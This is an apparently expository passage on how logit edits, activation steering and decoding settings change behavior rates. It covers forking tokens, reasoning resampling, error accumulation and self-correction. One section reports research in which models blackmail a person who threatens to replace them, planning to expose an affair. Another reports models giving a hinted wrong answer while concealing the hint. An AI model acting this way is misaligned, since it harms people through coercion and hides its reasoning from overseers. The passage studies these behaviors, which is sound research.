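Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit only while the model chose its first token. At that step they also blocked every token without a letter or digit, so that the answer couldn't open with a line break or punctuation. From the second token on, the model ran unmodified with greedy decoding. Because the edit comes after the last layer, it affects the rest of the answer only through the token it produces, so the method is in effect forced continuation with the correct first token.

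The edit produced the correct first token in 82.7–92.5% of failures, depending on the model, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5–38.0%. The edit still improved full answers in five Qwen3 models that Ruscio and Thompson tested separately. The mask alone gave a correct answer in 1.5–5.0% of failures, and adding the edit raised this to 20.7–37.1%.

A stronger edit to the first token's logits didn't produce more correct full answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, also adjusting the logit of the leading wrong token raised first-token success from 84.6% to 90.5%, but the share of correct full answers fell from 38.0% to 36.9%.

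The right first token doesn't always lead to the right answer, partly because many names share a first token. If the answer is "John Ford" and the edit makes the model write "John", the model may go on to name a different John. Ruscio and Thompson flagged wrong answers whose first token also begins another answer to the same type of question, though the flag doesn't show whom the model went on to name. Other answers went wrong after a first token that no other answer of that type shared. In both cases, the later tokens came from unedited activations, which didn't supply the rest of the name. First-token scores can also count an acceptable answer as wrong, because an alternative name may start with a different token.

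Ruscio and Thompson's counts imply that when a model found the correct first token unaided, its full answer was right 76–88% of the time, depending on the model. When the edit produced the correct first token, the full answer was right at most 35–45% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and a model that picks the right first token by itself usually has the rest of the answer available too.

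The continuation rate of the correct token varies from question to question and tends to be higher where the token is already likely. If a researcher estimated this rate from ordinary samples and used it to predict the edit's effect, they would expect about twice as many correct answers as the edit produced.

### Forking tokens

In a longer reply, the token that most affects the outcome can come anywhere. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens" in replies from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Replacing a forking token with another probable token substantially changes the distribution of final outcomes.

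Their search started from one reply, usually a greedy one. At each position, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions from each. A second model extracted the final answer from every completion. How often an answer follows an alternative is in effect a continuation rate, with that answer as the behavior. Averaging these rates over the alternatives at a position, weighted by their probabilities, gives the chance of each final answer at that point in the reply. Analyzing one reply took about a million tokens, so they studied only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

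Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled completion by its probability. Because sampling already favors probable completions, their estimates are biased toward the most likely continuations and aren't exact continuation rates.

A single token can still strongly affect the final answer. In a question about identifying an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the reply named Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara. In a physics question, the outcome was uncertain until the model wrote the first digit of its result, which had a 54% chance of being "9" and a 29% chance of being "8". In an arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

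Bigelow and colleagues searched for such jumps systematically by fitting a statistical model of abrupt changes in the outcome distribution over the course of a reply. They found at least one jump in 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of replies to multiple-choice knowledge questions and 27% of replies to grade-school math problems. They found jumps in only 7% of short stories and in no replies to puzzles about coin flips. Three tasks, including the knowledge questions, had many changes near the end of the reply.

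A reply may pass several forks without a jump. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that a coin-flip reply has, on average, only a 20% chance of finishing without sampling an alternative token that would greatly change the outcome distribution. For the other tasks, the averages ranged from 13% to 33%. Each such token may be improbable, but a long reply has many positions where one could appear.

An intervention can act through a fork like this. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in a model's final vector that favors common tokens over rare ones. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they reduced its contribution to 65% at every generated token. On a problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the host and answered 18. Where the model wrote the comma, "invited" had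 a probability of only 16%. The intervention made "invited" the most likely token there, and the model went on to count the host and correctly answered 15.

Under greedy decoding, the two replies were identical up to the fork, so comparing their first tokens would have shown no difference. This one illustrative case doesn't establish that forks explain the intervention's overall benefit, which was modest. At the best strength Liu and colleagues tried, the intervention removed about 14% of the model's errors on 1,536 problems, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. Only two of the nine models they tested had a statistically significant gain.

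### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Resampling at every token would take a lot of compute, so researchers often resample from the start of each sentence instead. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* for 20 solutions to hard math problems by a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the final answers that followed it with the final answers when a sentence with a different meaning took its place. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and returned to earlier work, mattered more than calculations.

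Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute, in which they interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by this measure. The two methods give different results because a calculation can be essential to the answer and still be almost certain to appear once the model has a plan. If the model has to answer just before the calculation, it may be wrong even though nearly all full continuations would end correctly. The forced answer token is then a poor estimate of the eventual outcome, just as a first token can be.

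This affects how to read some recent work on when a model commits to an answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the first point before the answer appears at which the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and never loses that lead. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies a similar definition, based on forced answers, to 1,276 decisions by agents. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a decision, the statement came a median of 523 tokens after the preferred action settled.

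In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the model usually moved to its final answer in a single sentence of its reasoning. The timing depended mostly on the model: this sentence often came after 13–23% of the reasoning for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, but after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These papers give good evidence that a model often settles on its preferred answer long after the first token but well before the end of its reasoning. However, making a model answer partway through its reasoning may place the decision too late, since an early plan can make an answer likely before the model can state it.

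In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a harmful behavior. They used a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, and collected from each of four models 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail. They sampled 100 continuations from each sentence, and a judge model classified the outcomes.

Models often wrote an idea again after the researchers had removed it, so replacing a sentence could make that sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore also looked at continuations in which the idea never came back. By this stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan, such as threatening to expose an affair, had the largest effect on the decision, while statements about the model's own survival had almost none.

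The same work shows a limit of forced continuation. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains of reasoning had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences of similar meaning that the model produced when resampled had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The continuation rate after an inserted sentence is correct for that exact text, but it may not apply to the text the model would have written to express the same idea.

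Some outcomes have no decisive point. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and sampled the rest 100 times. They repeated this, keeping more sentences each time.

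The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint influenced many small choices along the way. For example, the token "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. Measuring any single token would have captured only a small part of the hint's effect.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so some methods instead look for forks in the next-token distribution, at positions where several tokens are about equally likely. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that these tokens may lead to the same outcome, as when the probability is split between "company" and "company's". Its method samples continuations after each candidate token to check whether the outcome changes.

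The shortcut may still help in choosing where to look. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide where to branch. On one set of competition math problems, 83% of the branching points came during or just after a key reasoning step.

### What separates these cases

Yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice tests and classification labels resemble the experiment with a letter and a tool call, because the first token contains the whole decision and the rest of the reply only has to carry it out. If the rest of the reply reliably follows the label, a first-token effect is a good guide to the change in behavior on that same prompt. We can use forced continuation to check whether it does.

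When an answer is several tokens long, such as a name, the first token narrows the possibilities but doesn't complete the answer. Raising its probability helps only if the model can produce the remaining tokens. Interventions usually target questions the model gets wrong, where it is least likely to be able to produce them.

In reasoning and agent runs, the first token may contain no information about the outcome. Suppose that at least 99% of replies start with the same token, both with and without an intervention. Changes in how often each first token appears can then account for at most one percentage point of the change in the behavior rate. The rate could still go from 0 to 100% through changes at later tokens.

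## How does an effect build up or fade over later positions?

An intervention that stays on while a model writes can act at hundreds of tokens. Small effects at each token can add up to a large change in the behavior rate or to almost no change. The result depends on what the behavior requires and on whether the model carries each change forward or recovers from it.

### Once in 500 tokens, or 20 in a row

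Suppose a reply shows the behavior if a swear word appears anywhere in it. Assume for now that each token is a swear word with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that none of n tokens is one is (1 − q)^n, so

behavior rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If an intervention raises q from 0.001 to 0.003, the rate for a 500-token reply rises from 39% to 78%. At the first token, the same intervention changes the probability by only 0.2 percentage points.

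| Reply length in tokens | Rate at q = 0.001 | Rate at q = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 14% |
| 500 | 39% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The effect is largest at about 550 tokens. Beyond that it shrinks, because very long replies nearly always contain a swear word anyway.

Other behaviors require every token in a stretch to go a certain way, such as reproducing a 20-token passage word for word. If each token is right with probability q, the rate is q^20, so raising q from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly triples the rate, from 12% to 36%. For a 200-token passage, the same change in q makes the rate about 50,000 times as high, but it only rises from less than one in a billion to about one in 28,000, which may still be too rare for anyone to notice.

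The independence assumption does not hold for real text because each token depends on the ones before it. A model that has just written one swear word is more likely to write another, and a model that has reproduced 15 tokens of a famous passage will probably reproduce the sixteenth.

This can change the behavior rate a lot. Suppose one reply in 100 contains 50 swear words and the other 99 contain none. If each reply has 500 tokens, the average chance per token is still 0.001, but the behavior rate is 1% instead of 39%. An average chance of 0.001 at each of 500 tokens is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 50%. For the 20-token passage, a chance of 0.90 at each token is compatible with any rate from 0 to 90%.

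The at-least-once formula is exact if q is the chance that a swear word comes next, given that none has appeared so far, and this chance never varies. In practice, it varies between prompts. If it is 0 for half the prompts and 0.002 for the other half, the average is 0.001 but the rate is 32%. As with logit differences, we have to convert to a rate for each prompt before averaging.

### Do errors grow exponentially with length?

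The every-token calculation underlies a well-known argument that language models can't write long texts correctly. If each token has a chance ε of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the text, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this form of the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

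Their reply is that most tokens carry almost no risk. Grammar and the preceding text nearly determine them, and only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context or general knowledge. If k of the n tokens are key, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key is the error rate of key tokens and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. If e_non is close to zero, only k matters. If k levels off as the text gets longer, so does the chance of an error. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay.

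There is better evidence that only a small share of tokens are key than that their number, k, grows more slowly than the text's length, n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. How well a model predicts those tokens correlates closely with its performance on other tasks, while how well it predicts the other 91% hardly correlates at all. They present the slower growth of k as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance that the whole text is correct still decays exponentially. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token text would be correct 40% of the time and a 10,000-token text about 0.01% of the time.

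Pointing out that errors aren't independent doesn't refute the exponential argument either. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version that lets the chance of an error depend on the earlier text. It requires two conditions:

- As long as the reply is acceptable, the next token has at least some fixed chance ε of spoiling it.
- Once spoiled, the reply stays spoiled.

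The reply then stays acceptable at each step with probability at most 1 − ε, whatever came before, so it stays acceptable through n steps with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. "Acceptable" can include synonyms and paraphrases, so that only errors of substance count.

Majumdar also argues that earlier errors do more damage in a poem, where every part depends on every other, than in code, where most dependencies are local. The proofs support only half of this comparison. They show that in poem-like text, earlier errors lower the chance of success by a factor that shrinks exponentially with length. For code-like text, they rule out only a faster-than-exponential decline, so code could degrade at a similar pace. A perfect checker that inspects the partial text and repairs errors can only reduce this extra damage, and such checks are easier to build for code because many of its errors show up locally.

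Either condition can fail. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the chance of a new error may fall toward zero once the model has made its main decisions. The model may also correct an error after making it.

### Recovering from an error

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested how often models recover. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. Another model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the first model continued as if the whole text were its own. On a set of grade-school problems, the share of correct final answers was:

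| Model | No inserted error | Inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

For Command R7B, a spoiled solution nearly always stayed spoiled, so the exponential argument describes it fairly well. For R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025, one wrong number or operator usually did little harm. All four models write one token at a time, so the exponential argument can't hold for every model that does.

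Recovery also depended on which model had written the opening. When QwQ continued a faulty opening by another model, it reached the right answer only 24% of the time. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ's tendency to check its work depended on the style of the text it was continuing. They caution that inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own errors.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied a model's own errors. They collected failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from a 2026 math competition, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the solutions they plot, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Some decline was inevitable because they chose failed solutions and because later cuts left fewer tokens within the length limit. But the sharpness of the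 drop suggests that a few wrong steps caused most of it.

They then tried to make the model recover by inserting text at the cut. Adding "Wait", "Hmm" or an instruction to try a different way to the model's own reasoning made little difference compared with adding nothing. The same text worked much better as a new message from the user. A researcher who tracked the probability of "Wait" as a sign of self-correction could therefore easily overestimate what raising it would achieve.

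### Two routes from an early change to later tokens

A brief intervention can still affect later tokens after it stops, through the two routes described earlier: the text the model wrote during the intervention, and the keys and values it stored for the edited positions.

Belitsky and colleagues edit the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and make no edits at later steps. They argue that this is more stable than steering at every step, where each edit adds to the effects of earlier ones. But once the edit has changed a single token of the reply, that token also affects later ones, so the method's success doesn't show how much of the later effect comes from the edited keys and values and how much from the changed text.

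We can isolate the effect of stored activations by holding the text fixed. *VERS* (2026) did this for a method that steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. It ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens in total) through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. About 1% of tokens came right after an edit, and their probabilities changed by a median factor of 793. The probabilities of the other 99%, which the edits could affect only through stored keys and values, changed very little.

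So in this setting, steering worked mainly through what the model wrote right after each break. The stored activations may still have affected the final answers, because a change too small to matter at any one token could add up over the answers' average length of about 2,400 tokens, as in the swear-word example. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also found little carryover in a smaller measurement, where steering one token hardly changed the model's internal state at the next step. The paper recommends repeating the intervention throughout the reply.

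Once steering changes the text a model writes, that text can sustain the change without further steering. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer math problems directly, and its most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols such as "16" and "$". Steering made "Let" the most likely first token, and "Let" usually opens a step-by-step explanation. The timing of the steering mattered a great deal, partly because some direct answers ended after about three tokens. When only a single internal feature was steered, the benefit nearly disappeared if the intervention came after the first step.

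Text can also cancel a change. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B to answer English questions in other languages. When asked to name two types of desert biomes, the unsteered model began with "Two types". When steered toward Italian at the first step only, it began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "to the arid climate". The intervention produced the intended first token, but the next token turned it into the English word "due".

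In Scalena and colleagues' language experiments, steering at the first step alone almost never produced a reply in the target language, even though the edit also changed the stored keys and values for that position. Constant steering produced Italian, but at four times the normal strength the output was a nonsensical string of Italian words. The researchers also tried reducing the strength steadily to zero over the reply. This kept most of the effect and disrupted the text less, which makes sense if the Italian already written has more influence on the next token as the reply gets longer.

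### Steering only the beginning

For other behaviors, steering a single position can keep much of the effect of steering every token, as in the experiments by Zhu and Zhu mentioned earlier. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then stops. They tested it on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks concerned safety, sentiment and politeness. The other two required the model to give the final answer to a math problem either inside a box or as plain text.

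Brief steering also generally reduced the model's accuracy on other questions less than full steering did. In one example, steering the last prompt token led the model to open with "Sorry" and write a complete refusal with no further intervention. Full steering controlled the behavior more strongly in some settings, so the main advantage of brief steering is its balance between control and accuracy.

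In their main comparison of edit durations, Zhu and Zhu chose a strength separately for each duration, taking the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's original accuracy. A short edit could therefore be much stronger than a long one.

They also worked out how much stronger a single edit has to be to match many weak ones, at least within one attention component. If the attention weights stay fixed, adding λr at every position in a set S contributes the same as adding βr at a single position j in S, where

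β = λ × (total attention on the positions in S) / (attention on position j).

For example, if the steered positions together receive 30% of the attention and the last prompt token receives 6%, an edit to that token alone must be five times as strong to match their effect. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B against weak steering at 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one came closest on average to reproducing the attention output. They note that this strength may not be the best for controlling behavior, because repeated edits also change later activations.

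The formatting results are the most surprising because the effect of the brief edit must have lasted through all the reasoning before the final answer. Plain text is also the harder format, since these models tend to put math answers in a box.

The experiments don't show which of the two routes the effect took. To find out, a researcher could add the steered model's first few tokens to an unedited prompt and sample the rest. If the final answer was still plain text as often as with the steered model, the opening tokens would be enough to explain the effect. If the effect disappeared, the stored activations would be necessary for it.

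A single step may have worked here and failed for Italian because of the tokens it produced, although the models and steering methods also differ, so the results can't be compared directly. After "Sorry", a refusal is by far the most natural continuation, but "Due" is also an English word, so the text can easily continue in English. The effect of a brief intervention should last longest when the tokens it produces also make the behavior more likely at the next step.

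### Steering some of the tokens

Steering can also skip tokens throughout the reply. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with probability p, independently of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. For inducing fear or sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. The strength per token was the same in these comparisons. The best strength for each value of p tended to rise as p fell.

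They also tried steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt, which had less effect. For fear in Llama-3.1-8B, steering random tokens at p = 0.5 raised the emotion score about twice as much as steering the 32-token block. This is weak evidence against early steering, because they decided whether to steer the block once per reply, with probability p. At p = 0.5, about half the replies therefore received no steering, which alone would halve the average effect.

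A simple equation helps to interpret these results. It comes from Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, who use it as an approximation to analyze a steering method. Let a(t) measure how far the model's activations at token t point toward the target behavior, relative to their usual level without steering. Leaving out random variation,

a(t+1) = φ a(t) + g m(t),

where m(t) is 1 if token t receives steering and 0 otherwise, g is the size of the push, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the shift that carries over from one token to the next.

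After a single push, the shift is g, then φg, then φ²g, and so on toward zero. If every token receives a push, the shifts add up and level off at g/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.9, that limit is ten times the initial shift from a single push, and a single push loses almost 90% of its effect within 20 tokens.

According to this equation, steering half the tokens should produce half the long-run shift in activations. Keeping 95% of the reduction in toxicity therefore suggests that the toxicity score had almost stopped responding to larger shifts. The emotion scores fell off faster as p decreased, so they seem to have still been responding. All of these scores are averages from automatic classifiers, so they don't directly give the share of replies that a yes-or-no judge would call toxic or fearful. The equation also can't describe a brief push that has a lasting effect, such as an opening "Sorry" that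 settles the rest of the reply, because with φ below 1 the effect of every brief push fades.

If tokens differ in how much they respond to steering, the choice of which tokens to steer should also matter. In the second paper, Eshraghi and colleagues changed only how they chose the tokens, and kept the direction, the strength and the share of steered tokens fixed. One method picked tokens where the activations pointed least toward the target. Another also kept a running average, so it steered more when a reply had been off target for a while. When they steered few tokens, these methods had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random.

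Steering the tokens where the model was most uncertain worked worst when only a few tokens could be steered, perhaps because the candidate tokens at those positions often have nothing to do with toxicity or fear.

Steering only some of the tokens also does less harm to the quality of the text. On ordinary instructions, steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, from 23.0 to 41.2. The method with a running average steered half the tokens and raised perplexity only to 23.9.

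Grammar shows the effect of timing clearly because the verb sets a sentence's tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while steering it toward the past tense. Steering just before the verb gave "It was snowing". Steering after the model had already written "is" changed nothing, and steering over a longer stretch gave a sentence that began "It was a day". They examined only a few sentences this way, but the pattern fits the general formula for how much a token matters, in that steering has little effect on a behavior after the tokens that decide it.

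### Pushing toward a behavior and hindering recovery

In the cases so far, an early change has mostly either persisted in the later text or had little effect on it, but a model can also act against the change while the intervention is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave models 38 requests for explanations and steered every token toward an unrelated concept. They set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered toward body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation.

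The model explicitly restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies, and in 3.8% of them the last attempt was better than the first. Without steering, none of the models restarted in any of 7,892 replies. The four smaller models that McKenzie and colleagues tested improved on a first attempt in fewer than 1% of steered replies. The judge counted only explicit restarts, not replies that returned to the topic without one.

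To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and had the same model continue them without steering. This kept the text but removed the ongoing steering and the stored effects of earlier edits. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the comparison runs with steering, it corrected itself in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Successful corrections were therefore several times as common without steering, at roughly 7–13% against 1–1.5%.

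Off-topic text alone is thus enough to set off a correction, and the model doesn't need to detect the edit to its activations. The size of the difference is less certain. The openings came from replies in which the steered model later corrected itself, so they may have been especially likely to prompt a correction. In the steered comparison, the model answered the same requests from the beginning, and the selection excluded requests on which it had corrected itself early. A cleaner test would continue the same openings with and without steering.

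After a correction, the model also has to stay on topic while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared 447 self-corrected replies with two alternatives, all under steering. Continuations with no on-topic text before them scored 8.7. Continuations of an on-topic opening, matched in length to the text after the correction, scored 30.4. The model's actual text after its corrections scored 54.5. Earlier on-topic text clearly helps the model stay on topic, and something about the corrections seems to help further. But the comparison included only replies whose new attempt improved on the old one, which favored the actual corrections.

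An intervention can also change recovery. Telling the model in the prompt to stop and get back on track raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. In a separate set of runs, restarts were most common when steering was just below the calibrated strength. Much weaker steering gave the model little to correct, and much stronger steering made it repeat itself.

A simple model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose that after each sentence, a reply that is on topic goes off topic with probability a, and a reply that is off topic returns with probability b. In a long reply, the share of sentences that are off topic then settles at a/(a + b). With made-up numbers:

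| Intervention | a | b | Long-run share off topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Pushes off topic | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Hinders return | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Does both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

Steering that stays on can do both, because the edit that makes off-topic words likelier at the beginning also makes them likelier at the moment when the model might turn back, and again during its second attempt. In the table, the combined rise of 45 percentage points is well above the sum of the two separate rises, which is 27. (Even after the correction in the probability example, the model brought in a law from optics.)

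If the intervention stops, its effect fades. Suppose steering puts every reply off topic in the first sentence and then stops, so a and b return to 0.01 and 0.20. Ten sentences later, only 14% of replies are off topic. If b is zero, a reply that goes off topic never returns, and the share still on topic after n sentences is (1 − a)^n, as in the exponential argument.

A first-token measurement can detect some of an intervention's effect on a, but not its effect on b, because at the first token there is nothing yet to recover from.

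## How do temperature and other decoding choices change the rate?

Decoding settings such as temperature affect the choice of every token in a reply, so they can greatly change how often a behavior appears even when the model, the prompt and the intervention stay the same.

### From logits to the next token

Here is what the common settings do in the poem example, where "Thanks", "Great" and "The" have logits of 2, 1 and −1:

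| Setting | "Thanks" | "Great" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.705 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between them. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top token, so software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

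Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to remove the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together have enough probability to derail a long text. Top-k sampling also removes them, but because k is fixed, it keeps too many tokens where only one makes sense and too few where hundreds would.

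The order of temperature and truncation can change a token's probability. With p = 0.85 and a temperature of 0.5, applying the temperature first gives "Great" a probability of 0, because "Thanks" alone then reaches the cutoff. Truncating first keeps both tokens, and "Great" ends up with a probability of 0.12.

### The same shift at different temperatures

If two tokens have a logit difference of d, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is exp(d/T). A shift of s in the logit difference multiplies that ratio by exp(s/T), so a shift of 1 multiplies it by 2.7 at T = 1 and by 148 at T = 0.2. The change in probability still depends on the starting point. The table shows the probability of the first of two tokens before and after a shift of +1, for two prompts:

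| Temperature | Difference goes from −2 to −1 | Difference goes from −0.5 to +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.12 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.27 → 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 → 0.007 | 0.08 → 0.92 |
| Greedy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 nearly eliminates the effect on the first prompt and more than triples it on the second. We therefore can't predict from a logit shift measured on one prompt whether a lower temperature will make the intervention look stronger or weaker. We also need to know how close the two tokens' logits were.

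### A threshold under greedy decoding

Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4, and the behavior appears in 10% of replies that start with *a* and 90% of those that start with *b*. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives a behavior rate of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42.

Greedy decoding always produces the same reply, at least in principle, so its behavior rate on any one prompt is either 0 or 1. Assume that the greedy reply shows the behavior if it starts with b and doesn't if it starts with a. The model chooses a, so the rate is 0. Now let an intervention raise the logit of b:

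| Shift in the logit of b | Probability of b at T = 1 | Rate at T = 1 | Greedy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |

The tie is at a shift of +0.405, the log of 0.6/0.4. With greedy decoding, a researcher would conclude that a shift of 0.3 does nothing and a shift of 0.5 completely changes the behavior. With sampling, the two shifts raise the rate by 6 and 10 percentage points. Greedy decoding also can't show a behavior that appears only once in thousands of sampled replies.

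Averaging over many prompts smooths out the threshold in greedy decoding. Suppose each answer is a single token and the prompts' logit differences are spread evenly between −5 and +5. A shift of +0.5 then flips the greedy answer on 5% of prompts, and at temperature 1 it raises the average probability by 4.9 percentage points. These averages nearly agree, even though the effects on individual prompts are very different, but only if the logit differences are spread widely. If most prompts start just below a tie, the greedy rate rises much more than the average probability. If most start far below one, the greedy rate barely changes even though the average probability still rises.

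Even the greedy reply can vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can change when the software processes several requests together, and that the difference is enough to change the top token when two tokens nearly tie. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially in a common 16-bit number format but hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

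### When truncation removes a token

Temperature alone never makes a token impossible, but truncation does. In the earlier example of a 500-token reply in which each token has a 0.001 chance of being a swear word, 39% of replies contain at least one. If a top-p cutoff excludes swear words at every position, the rate is 0. An intervention that triples their probability may still leave them excluded, in which case the rate stays at 0 even though the first-token distribution shows the increase.

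A small change in a token's logit can greatly change its probability if the token is near the cutoff. Suppose the first token is a, b or c with probabilities 0.900, 0.052 and 0.048, and that p = 0.95. Together a and b reach 0.952, so top-p sampling excludes c. If an intervention adds 0.1 to the logit of c, the probabilities become 0.895, 0.052 and 0.053. Now a and c together reach only 0.948, so the software keeps all three tokens, and the probability of c jumps from 0 to 5.3%. Without truncation it would have risen from 4.8% to 5.3%. Top-k has a similar threshold, but c has to overtake another token to be included. With k = 2, it would replace b.

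An intervention can also move a token across the cutoff without changing that token's logit. If the intervention makes another token more probable, the running total reaches p sooner, which can exclude tokens further down the list.

### Why low temperature doesn't favor the most probable replies

It is tempting to think that a low temperature makes a model's most probable replies more common. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception. Favoring the most probable replies would mean raising the probability of each whole reply to a power α greater than 1, then dividing by a single constant so that the results add up to 1:

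P_whole(y) = P(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ P(y′)^α over all replies y′.

Sampling at temperature T = 1/α applies the same power to each token, but it rescales at every step. After the text s, it divides by Z(s) = Σ p(v | s)^α, where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Multiplying the steps together gives

P_token(y) = P(y)^α / [Z(s₁) · Z(s₂) · … · Z(sₙ)],

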